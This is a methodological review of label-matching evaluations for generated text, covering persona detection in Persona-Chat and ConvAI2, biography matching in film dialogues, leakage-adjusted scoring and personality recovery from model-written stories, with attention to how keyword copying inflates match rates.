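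If the rater's answers had nothing to do with the stories, H would be about (B/N) × (C/N) rather than 1/k, where N is the total number of judgments. This chance level is 0.22 for family, 0.04 for religion and 0.07 for fighting. The family score is less than twice its chance level, while the other two are six or seven times theirs. A rater who answered "family" every time would have a match rate of 100% for that label and an H of 0.33, which is exactly chance.

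*DAVID*, a paper on software that changes the emotional tone of recorded speech, compares each rater's unbiased hit rate with that rater's own chance level. This matters because raters favour different answers, and these biases can cancel out when the answers are pooled.

Unbiased hit rates look low to anyone used to percentages. In *An investigation of the effect of race-based social categorization*, people sorted faces into seven categories, and the average unbiased hit rate was 0.86 for happy faces and 0.20 for fearful ones. If raters use all seven answers equally often, the unbiased hit rate is the square of the match rate, so 0.20 corresponds to a match rate of about 45%, and chance is 1/49, or 0.02. People were bad at recognising fear but did far better than they would have by guessing.

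When each label has the same number of texts, the correction matters mainly for claims about individual labels. It wouldn't have fixed the problem in Russell's experiment. If every rater calls an angry face "disgust" because the list lacks a better word, and the researcher counts "disgust" as correct, H can still be 1.

### The same problems in a study of stories

Forced choice treats labels as mutually exclusive, but people don't necessarily see emotions that way. *Subjective and objective difficulty of emotional facial expression perception from dynamic stimuli* points out that people readily use several emotions to describe even a face posed to show one. Story topics overlap at least as much. A story in which two brothers fight at a christening fits "family", "religion" and "fighting", three of the six topics in the 2022 study. If someone asked for a family story, this one satisfies the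 request, but every "fighting" answer counts as an error.

Researchers could instead let raters tick every label that applies. A rater who ticked every label would always match, so the score would also have to count wrong ticks, as Wagner's measure does.

If raters can't answer "none", they have to label even a failed text. They had to call even NeoX's nonsense about the pig good, neutral or evil, and about a third of random picks would have counted as successes. Adding "none" would let the researcher report how often raters rejected every label, which a requester would want to know.

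Elimination across stories was probably a minor problem in 2022, because the segments were drawn at random and participants couldn't assume that each label would appear a fixed number of times. Elimination within a single list is harder to avoid. *The Meso-Expression Test (MET)* gives the example of someone cackling with amusement. If the other answers are anger, sadness and boredom, the right one is obvious. The test therefore uses plausible alternatives, such as other positive emotions.

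In the story study, "imagery" was especially easy to choose by elimination. A rater who found none of the other five topics in a flat account of a man waiting for a bus had only "imagery" left. That choice would count as a match if the generator had been asked for imagery, even if the passage contained nothing vivid. Adding "dialogue" and "suspense" to the list would at least have made raters consider how the passage was written.

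## Guessing a chatbot's persona in Persona-Chat and ConvAI2

*Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018) introduced Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations between people playing assigned characters, along with a test of whether chatbots could play a character. A person chatted with a bot, then saw two short character descriptions and chose the one that seemed to fit it. A contest called ConvAI2 used the test again later that year. The people who guessed the character also rated how engaging the bot was, so readers can compare the match rate with what people thought of the same conversations.

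### How the test worked

Zhang and colleagues paid crowdworkers to invent 1,155 personas, each a profile of at least five short sentences. They showed the workers an example, a vegetarian who likes swimming and whose father used to work for Ford. They then paired workers at random, gave each a persona and asked them to get to know each other. They used the resulting 10,907 conversations mainly to train bots.

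For the evaluation, workers chatted in the same way with a bot, without knowing it was a bot. They then rated its fluency, engagingness and consistency from 1 to 5. A bot that mentions its dog and then says it has no pets is inconsistent. Finally, they saw the bot's own profile beside a randomly picked one and chose which was more likely to be the bot's. The researchers call the share of correct choices "persona detection". It is a match rate in which the conditioning label is a whole profile and there is one distractor, so the chance baseline is 50%.

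The study compared two kinds of bot, each with and without a persona. One kind writes its replies word by word. Its plain version is called Seq2Seq and its version with a persona Profile Memory. The other kind, the key-value (KV) memory network, picks its replies from lines that people typed in the training conversations. It first turns the conversation so far into a list of numbers, q. If it has a persona, it then computes

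q⁺ = q + Σ s_i p_i

where p_i is the i-th profile sentence in the same numerical form. The weights s_i add up to 1 and are larger for sentences that resemble q. A second step of the same kind brings in replies that people gave at similar points in the training conversations, and the bot then uses the candidate reply closest to the result.

Because the weights always add up to 1, the profile influences every reply, even when the other person is talking about something unrelated. Zemlyanskiy and Sha (2018), in *Aiming to Know You Better Perhaps Makes Me a More Engaging Dialogue Partner*, point out the same weakness in Profile Memory, which nearly always reveals something about its persona.

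### Match rates with and without a persona

Zhang and colleagues collected 100 conversations for each bot, and for human partners as a comparison:

| Partner | Persona | Fluency | Engagingness | Consistency | Persona detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Yes | 4.31 | 4.25 | 4.36 | 0.95 |
| Seq2Seq | No | 3.17 | 3.18 | 2.98 | 0.51 |
| Profile Memory | Yes | 3.08 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 0.72 |
| KV Memory | No | 3.81 | 3.88 | 3.36 | 0.59 |
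| KV Profile Memory | Yes | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 0.81 |
| Twitter language model | No | 3.21 | 1.75 | 1.95 | 0.57 |
| Film subtitles 2018, language model | No | 2.85 | 2.13 | 2.15 | 0.35 |
| Film subtitles 2009, language model | No | 2.25 | 2.12 | 1.96 | 0.38 |
| Film subtitles 2009, KV Memory | No | 2.14 | 2.22 | 2.06 | 0.42 |

The bots without a persona, Seq2Seq and KV Memory, are controls. With 100 conversations, the standard error around 0.5 is 0.05, so guessing should give a score between 0.40 and 0.60 about 95% of the time. Both controls scored within that range. With a persona, the scores rose to 0.72 and 0.81, increases of 3.1 and 3.5 standard errors.

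Two of the other controls fall below the range. A score of 0.35 means that raters picked the random profile almost twice as often as the "true" one. This is odd, because both profiles were equally irrelevant to what the bot said, but Zhang and colleagues don't comment on it. The six controls average 0.47, which is compatible with chance, but independent guesses would vary this much only about one time in a thousand. Perhaps a few workers did many of the chats, or the true profile appeared more often in a position that people avoided.

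The scores are probably less precise than would be expected from 100 conversations. The gain from adding a persona is still credible because it appears in both pairs of bots and in later work. Zemlyanskiy and Sha used the same test a few months later. Their three controls scored 57%, 47% and 49%, while versions with a persona scored between 61% and 79%.

Adding the persona to the KV network also lowered its engagingness from 3.88 to 3.50. The ratings had standard deviations of 0.98 and 1.17, so the standard error of the difference is √((0.98² + 1.17²)/100), or 0.15. The drop is 2.5 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.01. This is at most suggestive evidence that a persona made the bot less engaging, because it is one of six comparisons (two pairs of bots on three scales) and engagingness hardly changed in the other pair.

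There is no sign that a persona made either bot more engaging, and the most engaging bot in the table had none. Zhang and colleagues conclude that annotators found the bots with personas more consistent, but those gains are 0.16 and 0.08, both less than one standard error. A persona clearly helped only on detection.

### Shared words

One of the printed conversations shows how a bot can pass the test. The KV bot's character is an introverted romance novelist who lives on a faraway island with two cats. Early on, the bot says it has no pets and spends its free time writing. It mentions its writing in most of its later replies, and when its partner asks whether it likes watching sports, it answers with a remark about the band Kings of Leon.

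Anyone who saw this profile beside a random one would choose the writer despite the denial about pets, because the rater has to choose between whole profiles and one recognisable fact out of five is usually enough. But someone who had asked for this character would notice that the cats were missing.

Zhang and colleagues also had a program guess the profiles in these conversations. It compared texts only by the words they shared, giving more weight to rare words. For each conversation, it compared the true profile with 100 wrong ones. Using only the lines of the KV bot with a persona, it scored a wrong profile above the true one 1.1% of the time, while the people who had talked to the bot chose the wrong profile 19% of the time. For the KV bot without a persona, the program's error rate was 51.2%, about what chance would give.

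This is strong evidence of keyword leakage. A program that can only match shared words did much better than people did, though this doesn't prove that people relied on those words. The program's error rate was somewhat higher, at 5.7%, on the human side of the same conversations, so the bot's lines revealed more about its persona than the human speakers' lines did about theirs.

The researchers foresaw part of the problem and told the workers not to copy their profiles into the chat. The software rejected messages that did. A new group of workers also rewrote every profile in different words. "I am very shy" became "I am not a social person", and a fan of basketball could become a fan of Michael Jordan.

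They used the revised personas in an automatic test. A program sees part of a conversation between two people and has to pick the real next line from 20 candidates, so chance is 5%. The table gives the share of correct picks when the program has no profile of the speaker, the original profile or the revised one:

| Program | No persona | Original persona | Revised persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information retrieval (word overlap) | 21.4% | 41.0% | 20.7% |
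| Starspace | 31.8% | 49.1% | 32.2% |
| Profile Memory (ranking version) | 31.8% | 50.9% | 35.4% |
| KV Profile Memory | 34.9% | 51.1% | 35.1% |

The original profile nearly doubled the score of the information-retrieval baseline, while the revised one was no better than having no profile. Starspace and the KV network, which learn which words have related meanings, also lost almost all of their gain with the revised profile. Profile Memory kept about a fifth of its gain. The profiles were useful mainly because people had reused words from them, despite instructions not to.

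The human raters chose between original profiles. Showing them the revised versions would have been a simple test of how much they relied on shared words. If a bot said it had just got its nails done, they would have had to connect that with the revised line "I love to pamper myself on a regular basis".

### The ConvAI2 contest

ConvAI2 was a competition at the 2018 NeurIPS conference to build the best bot for the Persona-Chat task. Twenty-three teams submitted bots for automatic scoring (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019, *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*). Seven qualified for the human evaluation, but one declined to take part. Workers had about 100 short conversations with each of the other six. They then rated how much they had enjoyed talking to the bot, on a scale from 1 to 4, and chose which of two personas was the bot's.

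| Team | Engagingness (1–4) | Persona detection |
|---|---|---|
| Lost in Conversation | 3.11 | 0.90 |
| Hugging Face | 2.68 | 0.98 |
| Little Baby | 2.44 | 0.79 |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 2.33 | 0.93 |
| Happy Minions | 1.92 | 0.46 |
| ADAPT Centre | 1.60 | 0.93 |
| KV Profile Memory (baseline) | 2.44 | 0.76 |
| Human | 3.48 | 0.96 |

People enjoyed ADAPT Centre's bot least, yet they identified its persona 93% of the time, compared with 96% for human partners. The difference was less than one standard error. By match rate alone, the bot played a character about as well as a person did. But in a printed conversation, it wrote that it loved scuba diving "yesterday" and told a newly divorced man considering a trip to the beach that "you should go with your job yesterday".

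Mohd Shadab Alam's bot had the same match rate. In its sample conversation, it says it has just finished a book, then "i don't read much, i am more into reading", and then twice more that it loves to read. The worker gave it the lowest possible score.

Across the six teams, the rank correlation between engagingness and detection is about 0.15, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the teams in the same order. Six teams are too few for a good estimate, and removing Happy Minions, which came last on detection and second to last on engagingness, changes the correlation to about −0.15.

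The match rate did reveal a failure in Happy Minions. It scored 0.46, as one would expect from a bot without a persona, and in its sample conversation it mostly says that it isn't sure what the other person means.

Dinan and colleagues suggest that copying explains the high match rates. They often saw bots repeat persona sentences "almost verbatim", which could make a persona easy to detect and a conversation dull. They don't report how often each bot did this, so readers can't check whether ADAPT Centre's bot copied more than the winner's.

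A bot could score high without copying whole phrases, though. In *TransferTransfo*, Wolf, Sanh and colleagues (2019) describe Hugging Face's entry, which had a filter to stop it from copying word sequences from the profile, something they say the contest rules forbade. Their bot still had the highest match rate, two points above that of human partners.

They also found that they could adjust how much the bot talked about its profile. The bot chose between possible replies partly by a classifier's estimate of how well each one followed from the profile and the conversation. Giving this estimate more weight kept the replies closer to the persona sentences but made them less varied. A team could presumably have raised its match rate this way without improving the conversation.

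Hugging Face finished second because people enjoyed talking to Lost in Conversation's bot more. Dinan and colleagues read a sample of the chats and found that the common complaint about Hugging Face's bot was that it asked too many questions. In 100 conversations it began a reply with a question word 107 times, compared with 12 times for people, and the persona test does not penalise this.

### When bots ask more questions

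Asking questions can lower the match rate, because a bot that asks about the other person says less about itself. *What makes a good conversation?* (2019) describes a larger evaluation that used ConvAI2's two questions and several additional ratings to compare 28 versions of a chatbot, each with more than 100 raters. Six of the versions differed in how often they asked questions, from 2% of replies to more than 99%. As questions became more frequent, persona detection fell at every step, from 0.86 to 0.72. The version that asked questions in about two thirds of its replies had the highest engagingness score of the six, 3.07, and a detection score of 0.80.

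This seems to contradict the complaint about Hugging Face's bot, but the number of questions may matter less than whether they follow from the conversation.

Across all 28 versions, the rank correlation between engagingness and detection is about 0.21, too low to distinguish from zero. The study's counterpart to ADAPT Centre is a version of the bot pushed strongly towards rare words. Raters identified its persona 92% of the time, the same rate as for human partners, but its engagingness was 2.40, compared with 3.31 for people. A slightly weaker setting of the same control produced the reply "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test". Rare words may well have helped the raters, since they often distinguish one profile from another.

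Zemlyanskiy and Sha made a chatbot more inquisitive by simulating how the other person might answer each possible reply, then choosing the reply likely to reveal the most about that person. With this method, their best model's engagingness score rose from 3.70 to 4.27 out of 5, while persona detection fell from 79% to 70%.

They attribute the fall to the extra questions, but the inquisitive version also used a different method of searching for replies, and that method alone had already lowered detection to 61%. With about 100 conversations per version, a fall of nine points could also be due to chance. The rise in engagingness is about 3.5 standard errors, so it is much less likely to be. A requester who wanted an enjoyable partner would prefer the inquisitive bot, but selecting by match rate would give them the plain one.

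### What later evaluations kept

Some later work on personas no longer asks raters to guess the persona. In *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, Zhang and Traum (2026) evaluated replies to ConvAI2 conversations using ratings and rankings from two people and two language models. Zhang and Traum criticise replies that introduce the persona abruptly. In one case, the speaker has just said that he is an electrician in Texas, and the bot continues for him with "I'm a recluse and I build robots". That line would have made it much easier for a rater to choose between two profiles.

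*Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025) combines automatic measures of consistency and coherence with judgments by language models. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a language model marks each line of a conversation as consistent or inconsistent with the persona. This method uses no distractors, so the novelist who denies having pets can't pass just by being the better of two options.

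Other studies still infer a label but make the wrong answers harder to reject. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that a bot can recall every fact about its character and still behave out of character. They use a language model to judge three aspects of each reply, such as its attitude to the other person, and label each aspect "fits the persona", "unclear" or "doesn't fit". The 2018 raters had no "unclear" option.

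The choice of distractors also affected the results. When GPT-5.4 rated how well a reply fitted a personality trait, it scored the right trait above its direct opposite 98.5% of the time, counting ties as half. When the wrong answers involved a different trait, such as extraversion in place of agreeableness, the figure fell to 78.9%.

*PersonaEval* (2025) tests whether the judges, rather than the bots, can identify which character is speaking, on the grounds that a model that can't do this shouldn't grade role-play. Most of the language models it tested did worse than people.

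## Choosing among three similar biographies

In Persona-Chat the wrong profile was picked at random, so one recognisable fact was usually enough to reject it. In *When Harry Meets Superman*, Occhipinti, Guerini and Nissim (2025) made the wrong answers harder to reject by using the two biographies closest in meaning to the right one. Raters read a dialogue and chose one speaker's biography from the three. The researchers also measured how often the dialogues reused words from the biographies, so readers can compare match rates with copying.

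### How the test worked

The biographies come from PRODIGy, a collection of film dialogues with short first-person descriptions of the characters. Walter Sobchak from *The Big Lebowski*, for example, owns a security company and picks fights at a bowling alley with people who don't respect the rules.

The language model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote new eight-turn dialogues from a prompt containing a topic and both speakers' biographies, each cut to five sentences. The researchers used one version of the model unchanged (the prompted model) and fine-tuned another on PRODIGy. Each version wrote 625 dialogues for each of seven combinations of speakers and topics. Some combinations paired characters from the same film, and others paired characters from different films, such as Walter and Spider-Man. The rest involved ordinary people whose biographies were invented by another model, GPT-4o-mini.

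The researchers found these distractors with SBERT, a program that scores how close two texts are in meaning. An angry tone won't identify Walter if the other two candidates are also angry. But the biographies of two small-town sheriffs might differ in little except the name of the town, and then a single mention of the town would still give away the answer.

Raters always saw the lines of the speaker they had to identify. The four conditions in the table's rows differ in what raters saw of the other speaker. The main rater, called the judge below, was another copy of Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to do this task on real film dialogues. People recruited through Prolific rated a smaller sample. The chance baseline is 0.333 throughout.

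| Shown about the other speaker | Judge: real dialogues | Judge: prompted model | Judge: fine-tuned model | People: real and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography and lines | 0.820 | 0.755 | 0.594 | 0.509 |
| Biography only | 0.805 | 0.751 | 0.594 | 0.449 |
| Lines only | 0.588 | 0.742 | 0.517 | 0.474 |
| Neither | 0.577 | 0.735 | 0.515 | 0.351 |

The judge did best on the real dialogues when it was shown everything, but when it saw only the speaker's own lines, it did best on the prompted model's, by 16 points. It would be surprising if a small language model portrayed film characters more recognisably than the screenwriters who created them.

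### Copied words

The likely explanation is keyword leakage. Occhipinti and colleagues measured how often a speaker's lines contained at least one rare word from that speaker's biography, counting a word as rare if it occurs fewer than ten times per million words of English. The rate was 40.69% for the prompted model, 5.18% for the fine-tuned model and 5.84% for real dialogues. The prompted model, which copied rare words far more often than the fine-tuned model, was also easier to match in all four conditions.

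A rough calculation shows how much copying could explain. Suppose the judge always identified a speaker who reused a rare word, and otherwise matched its accuracy on the fine-tuned model's text. When shown nothing about the other speaker, it would then score 0.407 + 0.593 × 0.515, or 0.71, on the prompted dialogues, compared with the actual 0.735. The copying also extended to common words. On METEOR, a measure of general word overlap, the prompted dialogues averaged 0.140 against their biographies, compared with 0.043 for the fine-tuned ones and 0.032 for real ones.

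The researchers conclude that the fine-tuned model captures deeper traits. In their example, a petroleum engineer talks to a glider pilot. The prompted model repeats terms from the two biographies, while the fine-tuned model portrays the engineer as a practical problem-solver helping the pilot with engine trouble, although most gliders have no engine.

Low overlap is weak evidence of depth, because a model that ignored the biography would have low overlap too. In dialogues between two invented people, the fine-tuned model reused a rare word only 0.72% of the time, but the judge could identify the speaker from their own lines in 41.5% of cases, only slightly better than chance. The model also copied more than the 5.18% average suggests for the original film pairs on their usual topics, which are the closest comparison to the real dialogues. Its figure there was 9.68%.

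### What people could recognise

The human evaluation consisted of 360 assessments, an average of 90 per condition. The split must have been somewhat uneven, since no whole number out of 90 gives 50.9% or 35.1%.

With 90 judgments, the 95% interval runs from about 41% to 61% when raters saw everything, and from 25% to 45% when they saw only the speaker's own lines. People could therefore do the task with full information, but there is no sign that they could do it from the speaker's lines alone. The two conditions differ by 2.2 standard errors, though that figure may be too high because three people read each dialogue. If the 360 assessments include all three readings, and two readings of the same dialogue correlate at 0.5, the difference is 1.5 standard errors. The two middle conditions are too close to the others to rank.

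Occhipinti and colleagues did not show human raters the prompted model's dialogues because copying might have made the task trivial. This was a sensible way to save money, but it left the study without an estimate of how much copying helps human raters, which is what readers of other label-matching studies would most like to know.

In interviews afterwards, the raters said several biographies could plausibly fit the same speaker and they often chose based on a small detail. So a wrong pick doesn't necessarily mean the dialogue failed. If someone asked for a belligerent veteran, dialogue that would also suit a different belligerent veteran still gives them what they asked for. Similar distractors make the test harder partly because the dialogue then has to be distinctive, which the requester may not have wanted.

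The judge outscored people, and the researchers conclude that language models surpass humans at this task. *PersonaEval* found the opposite on human-written dialogues from novels, scripts and videos, where people identified the speaker 90.8% of the time and the best models of 2025 did so about 69% of the time. The judge in the film study had trained on other dialogues from the same collection, while the people had not, so it may have learned patterns in the collection that have little to do with character.

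### Does hiding the other speaker reveal adaptation?

The four conditions were meant to show whether the model adapts to the person it is talking to. Suppose a young film enthusiast is talking to her little daughter. A model that adapts will write a conversation between a mother and a child, perhaps without mentioning films. A rater will struggle to identify the mother from this without knowing about the daughter. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore take a drop in the match rate under masking as a sign of adaptation.

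But a rater who sees the other speaker's biography can pick out a character's biography without reading the dialogue. In *12 Monkeys*, James Cole's biography says he is falling for his psychiatrist, Dr. Railly, and hers says the police asked her to assess James Cole.

If this is what causes the drop, it should appear mainly when the two biographies belong together. The judge's results for the fine-tuned model fit that prediction:

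| Speakers | Topic | Biography and lines shown | Neither shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same film | Familiar | 0.830 | 0.587 |
| Same film | Unfamiliar | 0.807 | 0.570 |
| Different films | Familiar | 0.558 | 0.565 |
| Different films | Unfamiliar | 0.560 | 0.572 |
| Film character and invented person | Familiar | 0.407 | 0.435 |
| Film character and invented person | Unfamiliar | 0.405 | 0.460 |
| Two invented people | Unfamiliar | 0.591 | 0.415 |

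Masking lowered the match rate by about 24 points for pairs from the same film, but made no difference or raised the rate slightly for mixed pairs. The researchers interpret this to mean that the model adapts to familiar partners and struggles with unfamiliar ones, which is also consistent with these figures.

The leakage explanation may still apply to the last row, even though invented people don't mention each other, because GPT-4o-mini wrote all their biographies. A judge that sees one of them may favour a candidate written in the same style. That would mislead the judge when an invented person talks to a film character. In those conversations, on familiar topics with everything shown, it found the invented person's biography only 26.2% of the time, which is 3.8 standard errors below chance.

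In a follow-up, *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?*, Occhipinti, Nissim and Guerini (2026) controlled what the generator knew, which allows a much better test. In one version, the model saw only its own character's biography, both in training and when writing. It could pick up hints from the conversation, but it could not adapt to the other speaker's biography. Hiding everything about the other speaker still lowered the judge's match rate from 0.830 to 0.760, a drop of 7.0 points. When the same model received both biographies when writing, the drop was 8.9 points.

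The drop was similar for a model trained with both biographies, at 12.0 points when it wrote without the other biography and 15.9 points when it wrote with it. So at least three quarters of the drop occurs even when the generator can't see the biography it is supposedly adapting to. The follow-up acknowledges that familiar pairs give the judge "a second route to the target", such as a shared film.

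The human results don't make the inference sound, because they pool real dialogues with generated ones. Masking lowered the judge's score by 24 points on the real dialogues and by 8 on the fine-tuned model's, so much of the 16-point drop among people may have come from the real dialogues, which screenwriters wrote.

### Scoring the leaks separately

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) met the same difficulty earlier, in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, when they studied whether a model's written explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer. An explanation can pass this test by stating the answer. For example, one model was asked what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard. It explained that they are "likely to be exhausted", and "exhaustion" was one of the options.

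Their remedy was to have a program play the observer and guess the answer three times: from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the explanation alone is enough, the item counts as leaking. For each group of items, leaking and non-leaking, they computed

gain = (share correct with both) − (share correct with the question alone)

and the leakage-adjusted score is the average of the two gains. Giving the groups equal weight stops the larger one from dominating. This matters because about 85% of human explanations leaked in one of their datasets and 97% in the other. Hase and colleagues don't consider a leak a fault in itself, since a good explanation usually points to the answer.

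The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On a set of commonsense questions, the observer predicted the answer 92.3% of the time from one model's explanations and 90.1% from people's. After the adjustment, the model's explanations scored −1.3 points and people's scored 14.7.

Asking for ratings instead wouldn't have solved the problem. When crowdworkers rated the explanations from 1 to 5, leakage predicted their ratings better than anything else the researchers tested, and the adjusted score hardly predicted them.

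For biographies, the speaker's lines would take the place of the explanation, and the rest of what the rater sees, including the other speaker's biography, would take the place of the question. The test for leaks has to change, because raters are supposed to be able to identify a speaker from their lines alone. A simple alternative is to count a dialogue as leaking if the speaker's lines contain a rare word from the right biography and none from the distractors.

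Suppose two systems write 100 dialogues each, and raters would pick the right biography 40% of the time in every group without seeing the speaker's lines:

| System | Leaking dialogues | Other dialogues | Overall match rate | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies often | 57 of 60 (95%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 73% | 27.5 points |
| Copies rarely | 9 of 10 (90%) | 45 of 90 (50%) | 54% | 30 points |

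For the system that copies often, the gain is 55 points when it copies and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 27.5. Its overall match rate is much higher than the other system's. But when it doesn't copy, raters who see its lines do no better than they would by guessing, while the other system's lines add 10 points even without copied words.

The two groups are more informative than the adjusted score, because half of the second system's score depends on only ten dialogues. The groups still need careful interpretation, since the characters a system portrays without copying may be the easy ones.

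The 2026 follow-up does split its results this way, but by words in the other speaker's lines. In one condition, the model playing the other speaker was given the biography that the judge had to identify. For example, Sam, from *Sleepless in Seattle*, is an architect who remodels homes, and in one dialogue the other speaker starts talking about remodeling and architects. Rare words like these appeared in the other speaker's lines in 135 of 4,375 dialogues. When shown everything, the judge was right about all 135, compared with 86.9% of the rest.

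Removing those 135 dialogues lowers the overall match rate only from 87.3% to 86.9%, so exact copying by the partner explains very little of it. But the partner revealed more than the count of copied rare words shows. When the judge could see the partner's lines but not their biography, it was right in 78.5% of the dialogues without a copied rare word if the partner's model had not seen the biography, and 83.9% if it had. As Occhipinti and colleagues point out, the count misses paraphrases, so it is a lower bound on leakage.

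### Later ways to discount a leak

Later methods are designed to measure what a text adds beyond what it leaks. *REV* (2022) compares an explanation with a "vacuous" one that combines the question and the answer into a statement, and counts only new information that supports the answer.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *RORA* that the 2020 score is undefined if every item leaks, because one of the two groups is empty. In their method, a small model finds the words that reveal the answer, and a second model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer. An evaluator trained on all the versions learns to ignore those words. Their score is the average increase in the log-probability that the evaluator gives to the right answer when it sees the explanation.

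On a set of true-or-false questions, human explanations scored 0.115. Adding a sentence that stated the answer raised this only to 0.119, and that sentence alone scored 0.038. When the score was simply the gain in accuracy, adding the sentence raised it from 0.138 to 0.406, and the sentence alone also scored 0.406.

Jiang and colleagues rewrite the words because blanking them out leaves clues. In English, a gap before the main verb may well be a missing negation. Removing biographical facts from a dialogue before matching could leave similar clues, since a blank in place of a town still favours the biography that names a town. Swapping in towns from the other candidate biographies would be safer.

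An easier precaution is to measure how well a text scores when it only leaks the label. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied tests in which a language model uses explanations to predict how a classifier will label new texts. Such tests replace class names like "surgeon" with "Class_0" to stop the model from labelling the texts itself. The researchers added a dummy explanation that only names the class, and it beat every real method they tested even though it contains no information about how the classifier works.

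Poché and colleagues recommend including a dummy like this whenever a test hides the class names. A label-matching study could do the same by inserting a sentence from the right biography into an unrelated dialogue. If raters matched these dialogues correctly more often than any generator's, a high match rate would be poor evidence of good characterisation.

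## Recognising personality in stories written by language models

Unlike a biography, a trait such as agreeableness contains no details a story could copy, such as the name of a town, so it has to show in what a character does and how they describe it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PersonaLLM*, gave language models personality traits, had them write stories and asked people to judge the writer's personality. Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic (2026), in *Stories of Your Life as Others*, started from the questionnaire answers of 290 real people, but used language models as the readers.

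### What people recognised

Jiang and colleagues used the Big Five, a standard way to describe personality by the five traits in the table below. Each persona was either high or low on each trait, which gives 32 combinations. In an example from their slides, they described the character to the model only as "introverted, antagonistic, conscientious, emotionally stable, and open to experience". They then asked the model for an 800-word personal story that doesn't explicitly mention these traits.

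GPT-3.5 mentioned them anyway in 97% of its stories, and GPT-4 in 32%. The researchers therefore picked 32 stories by GPT-4 that had passed a word filter, one for each combination. Five people read each story and rated its writer from 1 to 5 on every trait. Ratings of 4 and 5 counted as high, 3 as neutral, and 1 and 2 as low. Another five rated the same story knowing that an AI had written it. GPT-4 also rated the stories.

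| Trait | One rater, not told | One rater, told | Majority, not told | Majority, told | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Agreeableness | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Neuroticism | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Openness | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

The abstract reports that people can perceive some traits "with an accuracy of up to 80%", but only the majority vote on extraversion reaches that level. Individual readers were right about extraversion 68% of the time and did little better than chance on agreeableness.

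The researchers compare all these figures with a chance baseline of 50%, but a rating of 3 can't match either label, so someone who picked at random from the five points would be right 40% of the time. Ratings of 3 probably also explain how single raters could score 0.41 on neuroticism while the majority scored 0.59. If the raters had usually picked the wrong side, voting would have made the result worse, so many of their misses were presumably 3s.

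Jiang and colleagues conclude that a group of readers can perceive all five traits, but the evidence is good only for extraversion, where the majority judged 27 of the 32 stories correctly. For agreeableness, the majority judged 22 correctly, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in 40. For conscientiousness and neuroticism, it judged 19 correctly each, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in five.

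The ratings correlate with the personas' questionnaire scores on all five traits, from 0.22 for openness to 0.64 for extraversion. But the published p-values seem to be calculated as if the 160 ratings per trait were independent, although they cover only 32 stories.

The abstract also states that accuracy "drops significantly" when raters know about the AI, but the paper gives no significance test. Accuracy fell on every trait, but the drop for single raters on extraversion is about 1.5 standard errors. Average accuracy over all five traits fell from 51% to 47%, which is about 1.6 standard errors even if every judgment is independent. Each condition had only about 20 people, each reading eight stories, so a few unusual raters could have produced the gap.

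If the drop is real, it may have occurred because raters chose 3 more often, being reluctant to assign a personality to a program, rather than because they became worse at reading character. On four of the five traits, the ratings were less spread out when raters knew about the AI.

The stories suggest why extraversion was the easiest trait to recognise. The appendix prints the openings of ten, one for each end of each trait. The narrator has a "sanctuary" in four of them and a "sanctum" in a fifth. These five stories are supposed to illustrate antagonism, conscientiousness, emotional stability, being closed to experience, and introversion. Most of these narrators are probably introverts as well, since every persona had a setting for all five traits and GPT-4 evidently tended to write introverts the same way. Readers who meet a narrator alone with a book learn a lot about the narrator's extraversion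 but not much about their conscientiousness.

The word filter didn't remove all the obvious clues either. It was meant to exclude stories containing words such as "extrovert", but that word describes a neighbour in one of the ten. The extroverted narrator doesn't use the word but is "an individual who thrives in the company of others", which is close to a definition. Plain statements didn't always help, though. The unconscientious narrator admits to being known among colleagues as less than diligent about planning, but only two of five raters got that trait right.

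### From a questionnaire to a life story and back

Wigler and colleagues used the HEXACO questionnaire, which measures honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. They also had nine other scores for each participant, including social anxiety and several kinds of trust. Their procedure has three stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 receives a participant's 60 HEXACO answers and other scores, with some biographical facts and a description of their appearance. It writes a personality description of about 1,000 words, addressed to the model that will play the person.
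2. GPT-4.1 plays the person in a life story interview of 24 questions, a format developed by the psychologist Dan McAdams. The answers come to about 8,000 words.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads only the interview and answers the 60 questions as it thinks the narrator would.

The researchers then correlated the recovered scores with the participants' own. The correlation averaged 0.750 over the six traits, where 1 would mean the recovered scores kept all the differences between people in proportion. Extraversion was again the easiest trait to recover, at 0.825, and conscientiousness the hardest, at 0.682.

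Wigler and colleagues describe their result as 85% of the human ceiling, which they take from Henry and colleagues (2022), who found a median correlation of 0.887 when 416 people took a HEXACO questionnaire twice, 13 days apart. The procedure could in principle exceed that figure and score 1, because its first model had a copy of the original answers, whereas people who retake a questionnaire have to answer it afresh. Henry and colleagues also used a longer version of the questionnaire, with 100 questions.

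The personality descriptions are a more useful comparison, and when Sonnet scored them directly, the correlation was 0.882. The stories therefore kept most, but not all, of the information in the descriptions.

The result held across all ten models used as the writer, with average correlations from 0.638 to 0.740. Sonnet was the best scorer but ranked second to last as a writer, so a model that recognises personality well doesn't necessarily portray it well.

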